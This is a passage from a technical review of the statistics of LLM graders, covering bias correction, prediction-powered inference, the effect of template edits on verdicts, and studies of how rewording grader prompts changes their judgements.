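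The corrected rate is uncertain for three reasons. The team estimates $p$ from $n$ unlabelled answers, $q_0$ from $m_0$ labelled bad answers and $q_1$ from $m_1$ labelled good ones. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources in one variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Before calculating it, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, and about two of each to the counts used to estimate $p$. This makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few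 values of $\theta$.

With 300 labels, of which 180 are good answers and 120 bad, and 19,700 unlabelled answers, the science grader's corrected rate has a margin of ±5.6 points. The unlabelled answers contribute only 3% of the variance, so grading more of them hardly helps. The teachers' 300 marks alone would give a slightly smaller margin, ±5.5 points, because the correction removes the grader's bias but magnifies the noise in the error rates when it divides by $J$. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone.

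They mention that about 200 labels can produce an interval narrower than 0.1, but their example is favourable. Its grader has a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of the answers, so the corrected rate is 0 and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. With the same grader, a true rate of 0.5 and 200 labels split evenly, the formula gives a width of about 0.18.

The correction still works if the share of good answers changes, because neither error rate depends on that share. It does require each error rate to be the same in both sets, though. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by the common practice of using the same grader and prompting strategy throughout, but that justification no longer applies if the template changes.

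### One set of error rates for two models

The grader's error rates can also differ between the models being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, considers a team that measures these rates on one model's answers and uses them for two models. The estimated gap between the models is then the gap in their reported pass rates divided by $J$. If the grader is harsher on one model's answers, part of the reported gap comes from the grader, and dividing by $J$ enlarges that part along with the real gap.

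Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Some of its "errors" may be sound judgements, because rejecting bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer counted as an error. The comparison would still be wrong, because it was meant to estimate a difference in accuracy.

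Fiedler therefore recommends measuring $J$ for each model and reporting the difference, $\Delta J$, with an interval. A small $\Delta J$ does not guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. In mathematics, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero and the two models were practically tied (0.3 points apart). The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

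Scores on a scale have the same problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates an AI tool for practising job interviews. A new version of the tool gave written feedback that was shorter but 1.5 points better on a 25-point rubric. The simulated grader rewarded length and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. The grader's absolute-agreement ICC with the human scores was 0.83, which most teams would find reassuring.

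### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the science grader, it takes four steps:

1. Draw 300 of the 20,000 answers at random and have the teachers mark them.
2. Run the grader on all the answers. It passes 62% of the unlabelled ones.
3. Compare the grader with the teachers on the 300. If the grader passes 186 and the teachers pass 180, the grader is 2 points too lenient on average.
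4. Subtract this difference from the result of step 2, which gives 60%.

As a formula, with $\bar g$ for the grader's average and $\bar h$ for the teachers',

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} - \left(\bar g_{\text{labelled}} - \bar h_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

The method works for average scores as well as pass rates. With a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and a bad grader only makes the interval wider. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's contribution a weight $\lambda$:

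$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar g_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight approaches 0 as the grader becomes uninformative, so a poor grader does little harm.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. By their formulas, the science grader's margin is ±4.3 points with PPI, ±4.0 with PPI++ and ±5.6 with the older correction. By the formula that Arawjo recommends for planning, the 300 labels then give about the same precision as 590 labels without a grader.

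PPI is more precise because it assumes more. It corrects by an average difference, which depends on the mix of answers. The science grader is 2 points too lenient when 60% of the answers are good but 11 points too lenient when 30% are, so a difference measured on one batch can be badly wrong for the next. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason.

Arawjo also warns that the labels used for the PPI correction must not be the ones that guided edits to the template. Even looking through disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as using the labels this way. If the same labels are used for both, the grader fits those answers unusually well, and PPI underestimates its errors on other answers. Teams often edit a template because they have looked through such disagreements, so they need to set some labelled answers aside before they start.

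A correction can still be necessary when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, tests using a grader with a kappa of 0.81 falsely showed a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Two templates with nearly the same agreement

Suppose the team adds a line to the science template telling the grader to pass only complete answers. The table shows hypothetical results for the old template (A) and the new one (B) on 1,000 answers, of which 600 are good.

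| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Good answers: passed / failed | 540 / 60 | 480 / 120 |
| Bad answers: passed / failed | 80 / 320 | 40 / 360 |
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reported pass rate | 62% | 52% |
| Corrected with the template's own error rates | 60% | 60% |
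| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 46% |
| PPI with A's average difference | 60% | 50% |

After the edit, the grader wrongly fails 60 more good answers and correctly fails 40 more bad ones. These changes nearly cancel in the agreement figure, but both lower the reported pass rate, which falls by 10 points whatever the true rate is. If exactly half of the answers were good, raw agreement (0.85) and kappa (0.70) would be the same for both templates, but the reported rate would still drop from 55% to 45%.

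An outdated correction makes things worse. Uncorrected, template B is 8 points too low, but with A's error rates it is 14 points too low. Fiedler derived a formula for the bias that arises when a team borrows error rates from another model's answers, and the algebra is the same for rates borrowed from another template. With $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ for the changes in sensitivity and specificity,

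$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_A} = \frac{0.6\times(-0.1) - 0.4\times 0.1}{0.7} \approx -0.143.$$

Here $\Delta J$ is exactly zero, so a team would miss the change unless it compared sensitivity and specificity separately. Doing so takes little extra work because, as Fiedler points out, a new grader can be run on the old labelled answers. The teachers passed 180 of the 300 answers they marked. Template B would pass about 156, and either correction would bring the pass rate back to 60%.

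Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates how well a judge tells two classes apart from how readily it says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where $H$ is the share of good answers passed, $F$ the share of bad answers passed, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

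The grader has a $d'$ of 2.12 with both templates, so it distinguishes good answers from bad ones equally well with either. Only the criterion $c$ changes, from −0.22 (lenient) to +0.22 (strict).

A model's labels can understate how well it distinguishes two classes, because the labels also depend on its criterion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had four commercial models judge whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With all five versions of the prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages "AI". Yet one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, gave confidence ratings that ranked the messages fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt (0.5 is chance).

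*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the two templates. Ten models marked 600 answers to difficult questions, with the reference answer in the prompt. Varying the prompt's level of detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but the share of errors that were wrongful passes fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. Because the graders were wrong on only about 3.5% of the answers, this shift would lower the reported pass rate by roughly 2 points, far less than in the hypothetical example. The correct labels came partly from the graders' own majority verdicts, which may have made the graders look more accurate than they were.

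### What 200 labels can detect

If template B is simply a stricter version of A, 100 of the 1,000 verdicts change, all from pass to fail. In a random sample of 200 labelled answers, about 20 verdicts change, around 12 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. A split of 12 to 8 is not significant under McNemar's test, which compares two graders on the same items using only the items where one is right and the other wrong. With samples of this size, a real fall in agreement from 0.86 to 0.84 would reach significance only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,000 labels.

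Separate samples for the two templates would need about 5,000 labels each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for pairing in benchmark comparisons. Across 40 pairs of models, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items.

The fall in the pass rate is easy to detect on the same 200 answers. Template A passes about 124 and template B about 104, and all 20 changes are from pass to fail, which would happen by chance about twice in a million samples. Repeat noise would add some changes from fail to pass. Even if the two templates made their errors independently, about 36 answers would change from pass to fail and 16 from fail to pass, which is still a clear difference. A team can therefore check for a shift in scores by running the old and new templates on a few hundred unlabelled answers. It needs human labels only to find out which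 template agrees more closely with the teachers.

### Origin, order and resolution

Pass-or-fail verdicts show only which side of a threshold an answer falls on. A model of the score itself gives a fuller picture of what an edit can change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* writes the score of an answer $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\left(w\cdot z(x) + b\right).$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the grader's assessments of the answer on each criterion, such as accuracy and completeness. The weights $w$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b$ is an offset, and the increasing function $g$ turns the total into a score. The paper developed this model to describe what happens when one version of the underlying LLM replaces another, and its experiments produced an example of each kind of change described below. Applying the model to template changes is an extension of that work.

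Two papers give the extension some support. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as sources of noise around a single grader, but treats a prompt with a different structure or framing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. In one experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a model gave nearly every item the same score, and paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the differences between scores.

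In the example below, the original score is the average of accuracy and completeness, and the pass mark is 4. The last three columns show a lower offset ($b$ falls by 0.5), new weights (0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for completeness), and a flatter $g$ that moves every score 90% of the way to 3.5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Original score | Origin moved ($b$) | Order changed ($w$) | Resolution lost ($g$) |
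|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| Mean | | | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ranking, best first | | | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Answers that pass | | | 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 3 | none |
| Correlation with original | | | | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

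If the teachers' scores match the original column, the last two rows also show agreement with the teachers. An instruction to "mark strictly" would plausibly lower $b$, which reduces the mean and makes answer 2 fail but leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged. Adding 0.5 to every score, or lowering the pass mark to 3.5, fully corrects this.

Adding a sentence about factual errors to the rubric would plausibly change $w$. In the example, the mean and the number of passes stay the same, so a dashboard with only those figures would show no change, but answers 1 and 2 have swapped verdicts. No rescaling can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two answers with the same old score can now have different scores. An answer with 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness and one with 2 and 5 both used to get 3.5, and they now get 4.4 and 2.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proves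 more generally that, if the items are varied enough, an increasing function can convert the old scores into the new ones only if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old.

Without rounding or noise, a flatter $g$ preserves the ranking, and multiplying the distances by ten would restore the original scores. But graders round, and their scores vary between runs. Rounding the scores in the last column to whole numbers gives 4, 4, 4 and 3, which erases the differences between the first three answers. Multiplying by ten would also multiply the noise by ten. So the team has to go back to the earlier template or find another one that spreads the scores out.

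Moving from template A to template B corresponds to a change in $b$. However, when a grader gives only pass or fail, the team can correct the overall pass rate but cannot tell which of the failed answers used to pass. If the grader also returns a score, the team can also move the pass mark.

After a change in $w$, PPI with fresh comparisons can still recover the correct average for each model, although the individual answers remain in the wrong order. Correct averages may be enough for a leaderboard, but they do not correct an individual pupil's essay grade. New weights may also favour some models over others. For example, if accuracy counts for more, a model that writes short, accurate answers gains and one that writes complete but careless answers loses, so the grader's error rates change by different amounts for the two models.

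Real edits may well mix all three changes, in which case rescaling only partly helps. *LLM Judges as Raters* used 100 human-scored essays to adjust for graders' average severity, and the graders' typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160.

The model also assumes that $z(x)$ stays the same, which is doubtful for many template edits. Adding a reference solution, for example, may help the grader detect mistakes it used to miss. If so, rescaling the old scores cannot reproduce the new assessments, because the old scores don't reflect those mistakes.

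### Why answers near the pass mark change first

A small shift in $b$ can change a verdict only if the answer was already close to the pass mark. Between templates A and B, the answers that change are exactly the tenth that lie between the two thresholds. If the grader's total has normally distributed repeat noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$, an answer whose average total is $x$ passes a mark $t$ with probability

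$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 points and an edit makes the grader 0.2 points stricter. An answer exactly at the mark goes from a 50% chance of passing to 25%. Half a point above the mark, the chance falls from 95% to 84%, and a full point above, it stays over 99%. The same edit therefore changes many more verdicts on a test where most answers are borderline than on one where they are clearly good or clearly bad.

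*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested a version of this with four LLMs that label responses as safe or unsafe. When the rubric became more lenient, nearly all the changes went from unsafe to safe, as expected, and ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones. Gemini Flash changed its label on 50% of ambiguous items and 30% of clear ones, but the gap was much smaller for Claude Haiku, at 34% and 31%. Since so many clear items changed, either the rubric must have moved the threshold a long way, or the items that people find clear were close to the threshold for the models.

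Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a larger contrast. Changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts on ambiguous answers but 2.5% of all verdicts. However, they called an answer ambiguous if fewer than 90% of their grader designs agreed on it, so verdicts on these answers were bound to change more often.

Because the changes are concentrated in a small group, a team can use its labels more efficiently. It can run both templates on all 20,000 answers, find the roughly 2,000 whose verdicts differ, and have the teachers mark a random 200 of those. In the example, template A would be right on about 120 and template B on about 80, a difference that 200 labels can detect about four times out of five. A's 20-point lead on this tenth of the answers makes its overall agreement 2 points higher than B's. These labels can't replace the random sample for estimating sensitivity, specificity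 or the PPI correction, because they cover only the answers on which the two templates disagree.

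## Experiments that change only the wording of the instruction

The simplest template edit to study is a rewording of the instruction that keeps the criterion, the scale and the answer labels, and so should not change the verdicts. The experimenter runs the grader on the same items with each wording and compares the results. Because graders also give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated, the experiment has to measure this repeat noise first, before attributing any changes to the wording.

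### How often a grader disagrees with itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as graders, three times each, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the graders decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between a grader's runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench comparisons, it was lower for all three, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench examples. Testing two wordings on such a grader, with one run each, would therefore produce many changed verdicts even if the wording had no effect.

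Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise more for some graders than for others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the grader's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates are probably high because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and randomised their order between runs, so position bias may account for some of the flips.

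For an experiment on wording, a temperature near zero seems the better choice, with repeat runs to measure the remaining noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against switching off random sampling because doing so lowered agreement with human labels, but the drop was 0.2 to 0.7 points of balanced accuracy, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

### Rewording measured against repeat noise

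*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison. It has 880 items from datasets with human labels, and the paper reports results for 25 graders from eight companies, nearly all run at temperature zero. The graders rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, judged whether statements were factually correct, chose the more relevant of two passages, and chose the better of two chatbot answers. In the last two tasks, they received each pair in both orders. Wei and colleagues had studied the effect of grader templates in 2024, on tasks used in training models to follow human preferences, but with a different measure.

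Each task has five versions of its instruction, and each item comes with two of them. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The grader judges the item twice with each version. The result is the rate at which its verdicts agree across the two wordings minus the rate at which they agree when the wording stays the same.

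The algebra shows what this difference measures. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the grader gives label $k$ under the first wording, and $q_k$ the probability under the second. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs with the same wording agree, averaged over the two wordings, with probability $\tfrac12\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right)$. Subtracting gives

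$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac12\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

This is zero if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities, and negative otherwise. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a nonzero value is therefore not very informative. They instead check whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they set after seeing the first grader's results.

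Because of the squares in the formula, noise also makes the effect of wording look smaller. A grader without noise that passes an answer under one wording and fails it under the other has a $\Delta$ of −1 on that answer. A noisy grader that passes the answer 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other has a $\Delta$ of only −0.16, although its usual verdict has also flipped. The study therefore doesn't interpret results where a grader's agreement with itself is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of grader and task.

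| Task | Labels | Items | Graders included | Average $\Delta$ | Loss above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual correctness | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two answers | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

Rewording the instruction changed about 6 more verdicts in 100 on factual correctness than repeating it did, and about 18 more on coherence. Including the noisier graders would reduce the coherence figure to 15.8 in 100 and leave the others nearly the same.

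The results in the last column depend on whether the graders count as independent. Seven of the 25 come from Alibaba's Qwen series, and models from one company share training data and methods, so they may well share a weakness. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat each company's models as a cluster, which makes the standard errors about one and a half times as large. If they had counted every grader as independent, all four tasks would have passed the threshold.

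Most of the large effect on coherence comes from the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074, only about 1.3 times the loss on factual correctness. Most scores that changed moved by a single point. This is also a reason not to trust a two-label grader too much, since it can move considerably closer to failing an answer before its verdict changes. On a five-point scale, the same shift may already have lowered the score from 4 to 3.

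The loss of agreement from rewording on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that wraps a model so that it can carry out longer tasks) lowered its agreement with itself on coherence from 0.998 to 0.684 and its agreement across wordings from 0.792 to 0.560. The loss from rewording, which is the difference between these two measures, appeared to shrink from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the grader had become less dependable on both.

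### Why the first version was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense, which tested three graders, all from Anthropic, after reviewers found faults in it. Its 75 items were written into the program code, although the paper described them as coming from benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the pairwise tasks, so a grader that answered "A" every time seemed perfectly stable. One factuality instruction asked whether the text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "YES", so a grader that understood both questions gave opposite answers and was counted as inconsistent. The rate of these false inconsistencies was nearly the same for every grader, which suggests that the test caused them.

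With 25 graders, the differences between graders are about as large as those between tasks, the newest Gemini model is the most stable of the 16 graders with usable results on all four tasks, and rewording has a clear effect on factual correctness. These results overturn several conclusions in the first version, which used the old data and reported that the task matters more than the choice of grader, that the newest models are the least consistent, and that rewording has no effect on factual correctness.

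The rebuilt version has its own gaps, since it includes no OpenAI model and nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement. The missing check seems minor for coherence, because all five instructions use a scale from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent). It is hard to find a difference in meaning between them that would justify changing nearly one score in five.

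### Rewording a safety policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* checked much more strictly that its rewordings kept the original meaning. Its graders read a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. An LLM rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change the verdict: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions into a section at the start. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six properties of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allows.

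The study takes the share of verdicts that change after the instruction is reworded and subtracts the share that change when the identical prompt runs again at temperature zero.

| Grader | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites | Repeat noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
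| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look nearly twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a range of 3 to 6 points on average for their two-label tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fall within that range, Gemini 3 Flash is above it, and the two OpenAI models are below it.

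But the subtraction probably goes too far. The repeat noise is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, while the study appears to compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of three runs, which is steadier than any single run. When one of the three runs differs, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one run departs from the majority. GPT-5.4-mini's noise would therefore be 3.4% when measured against the majority, and its excess would be 4.5 points. The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.38 between rewrites and repeats for this grader, which fits a noise rate of 3.4% much better than one of 6.8%. The right noise rate lies between the two, because a majority of three can itself be due to chance. The same correction would leave GPT-5.6-sol with a small positive excess.

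Moving the exceptions to the front did the most damage for two of the three graders with a significant effect, reaching 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The grader called this unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe when the exceptions came first, although none of them applied. Perhaps the order changes which rule the model gives most weight to. If so, a developer who reorders a long rubric to tidy it could change verdicts even if the criteria stay the same.

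A grader's stability on one prompt poorly predicts its stability on another. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four small graders under the first policy and the least stable under a second. The graders also changed their verdicts on mostly different items. For any two graders, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the items where at least one did.

### Larger effects from looser paraphrases

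Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report far larger effects. They tested five models on 12 datasets with five wordings of each prompt. When they ran the same wording five times at a temperature close to zero, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their main table, though their text gives 0.24. Agreement across wordings was highest (0.69) when graders checked whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and lowest (0.26) when they rated the overall quality of a dialogue. People who received the same rewordings reached 0.80. Raising the temperature to 0.7 without changing the wording lowered the graders' kappa to 0.39, about as much as rewording did.

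The use of kappa may explain part of the difference from the other two studies, since kappa can be low even when few verdicts change if most verdicts fall in one category. It can't explain all of the difference, because the share of identical verdicts also fell, from 90% in the repeat runs to 32% on the yes-or-no tasks.

The paraphrases were also looser. An LLM wrote them, and they differ in the grader's assigned role, the context and the output instructions. One original prompt was "Is the response understandable?" and its paraphrase was "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful grader might answer yes to the first and no to the second. When annotators rated whether pairs of prompts called for the same task, the average was 76 out of 100, a much weaker standard than unanimous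 approval on six properties. Some of the effect that Subasic and colleagues attribute to wording therefore probably comes from a change in the criterion.

Their results rule out screening paraphrases with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The measure gave nearly all the pairs of prompts scores between 0.92 and 0.95, but agreement between the verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7, and more similar prompts did not produce more similar verdicts.

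Yagubyan also compared two templates on ten questions, running each of the two graders 20 times per question with each template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and question. Noise alone would explain perhaps one of these changes, since a majority of 20 runs matched the verdict of all 50 about 97% of the time in the main experiment. But 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than wording.

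### Changed verdicts and changed agreement

The figures from JudgeSense and the safety study compare a grader with itself under different wordings, so they don't show how rewording affects agreement with human raters. As with the hypothetical templates A and B, verdicts that start to match the human raters can offset verdicts that stop matching them. If rewording changes 6 verdicts in 100 on a two-label task, raw agreement could rise or fall by up to 6 points, or stay the same.

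When a grader is run again with the same prompt, many of its verdicts can change with little effect on its overall agreement with human raters. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary task, Qwen3's alpha of 0.79 implies that up to 11% of its verdicts differed between two runs, but its balanced accuracy against the human labels had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across runs. This noise cancels out over many items because every run has the same expected accuracy. Changes caused by a new wording may not cancel out, because the wording can push verdicts in one direction.

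In the safety study, adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number or notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts (before subtracting noise), mostly from safe to unsafe. Such shifts raise the reported rate of unsafe behaviour, regardless of how they affect agreement with human raters.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that rewording lowers agreement with human labels and can reverse the ranking of models. On the three datasets where they compare the default wording with the best of the five, the correlations, apparently with human scores, differ only slightly. They were 0.42 for the default and 0.44 for the best wording on the first dataset, 0.47 and 0.49 on the second, and 0.49 for both on the third. The full range may be wider, because the comparison omits the worst wording. Switching from the default to the best wording still changed many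 individual scores, which a developer who looked only at the correlation would hardly notice.

Agreement can also collapse. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people with research experience and 15 LLMs to write prompts for judging search results. Each wrote one prompt for a yes-or-no judgement of relevance, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for choosing between two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. Three models applied them to passages that assessors had already labelled for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. These are the results for GPT-4o:

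| Judgement | Measure of agreement | LLM-written prompts: mean (variance) | Human-written prompts: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Cohen's kappa | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.270 (0.098) |
| Graded | Cohen's kappa | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.215 (0.001) |
| Pairwise | Share of pairs in the expected order | 0.849 (0.000) | 0.578 (0.139) |

The paper's text contradicts this table. It describes binary and pairwise judgements as the least sensitive to the prompt and graded ones as highly sensitive, but in the table, the variance for GPT-4o with human-written prompts is about a hundred times larger for binary judgements than for graded ones. The binary variance of 0.098 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.31, which is larger than the mean. The text's claim does hold for the two smaller models with LLM-written prompts if the spread is measured relative to the mean. Mistral 7B's graded kappa,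 for example, averaged 0.008, so even a small spread is large relative to it.

Arabzadeh and Clarke don't explain the large variances, but a few prompts probably failed outright. If eight of the 12 human-written pairwise prompts had scored 0.85 and the other four 0.05, the mean would be 0.58 and the variance 0.14, almost exactly as reported. For binary judgements, failures that only reduce kappa to zero can't explain the reported variance, because with a mean of 0.27 and all values between 0 and 0.5, it could not exceed 0.062. Some prompts must have had a kappa well below zero or far above those of the LLM-written prompts. For example, ten prompts at 0.43 and two at −0.43 would give a mean of 0.29 and a variance of 0.10.

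We would expect a strongly negative kappa if a prompt swapped the meaning of 0 and 1, or if the software misread the answers, so the answer format is a plausible cause. Some prompts did produce whole sentences where the software needed a bare label, and Arabzadeh and Clarke had to clean up the output. If the format is the cause, the high variance is weak evidence of how GPT-4o responds to ordinary rewording. The prompts also weren't paraphrases of one another, because each writer started from the same guideline but was free to describe relevance differently.

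*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats consistency across prompts and closeness to human raters as separate properties. It gives each item $j$ a hidden quality $\theta_j$ that is the same for all versions of a prompt. With version $p$, the grader gives a score of at least $k$ with probability

$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\right)}.$$

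Here $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply that version separates good items from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality an item needs for an even chance of scoring $k$ or more. The study fitted this model to an original prompt and three versions of it, with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. For each version it calculated how much hidden quality varies among items with the same score. The grader counts as consistent if the standard deviation of this figure across versions is less than 10% of its mean. None of the seven LLMs tested met the study's standards on every criterion.

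Two graders can be about equally close to human raters and still differ greatly in how much they vary with the prompt's wording. When grading whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, GPT-4o varied by 5% between versions of the prompt and GPT-4o-mini by 92%. Yet the distance between the grader's distribution of quality and the human one was almost the same for both, at 0.55 and 0.57, so this check against human raters would not have revealed which grader was more sensitive to a typo. The check is also fairly weak because it compares whole distributions, and a grader that gave the right mix of scores to the wrong summaries would pass it. The study calculated the distance only for the original prompt, so we can't tell whether a typo or a synonym brings a grader closer to human raters or further from them.

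### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the options, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When an LLM grader read the answers instead, it fell to 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Where the conventional scoring was well designed, as on a set of mathematics problems, it was about as stable as the LLM grader.

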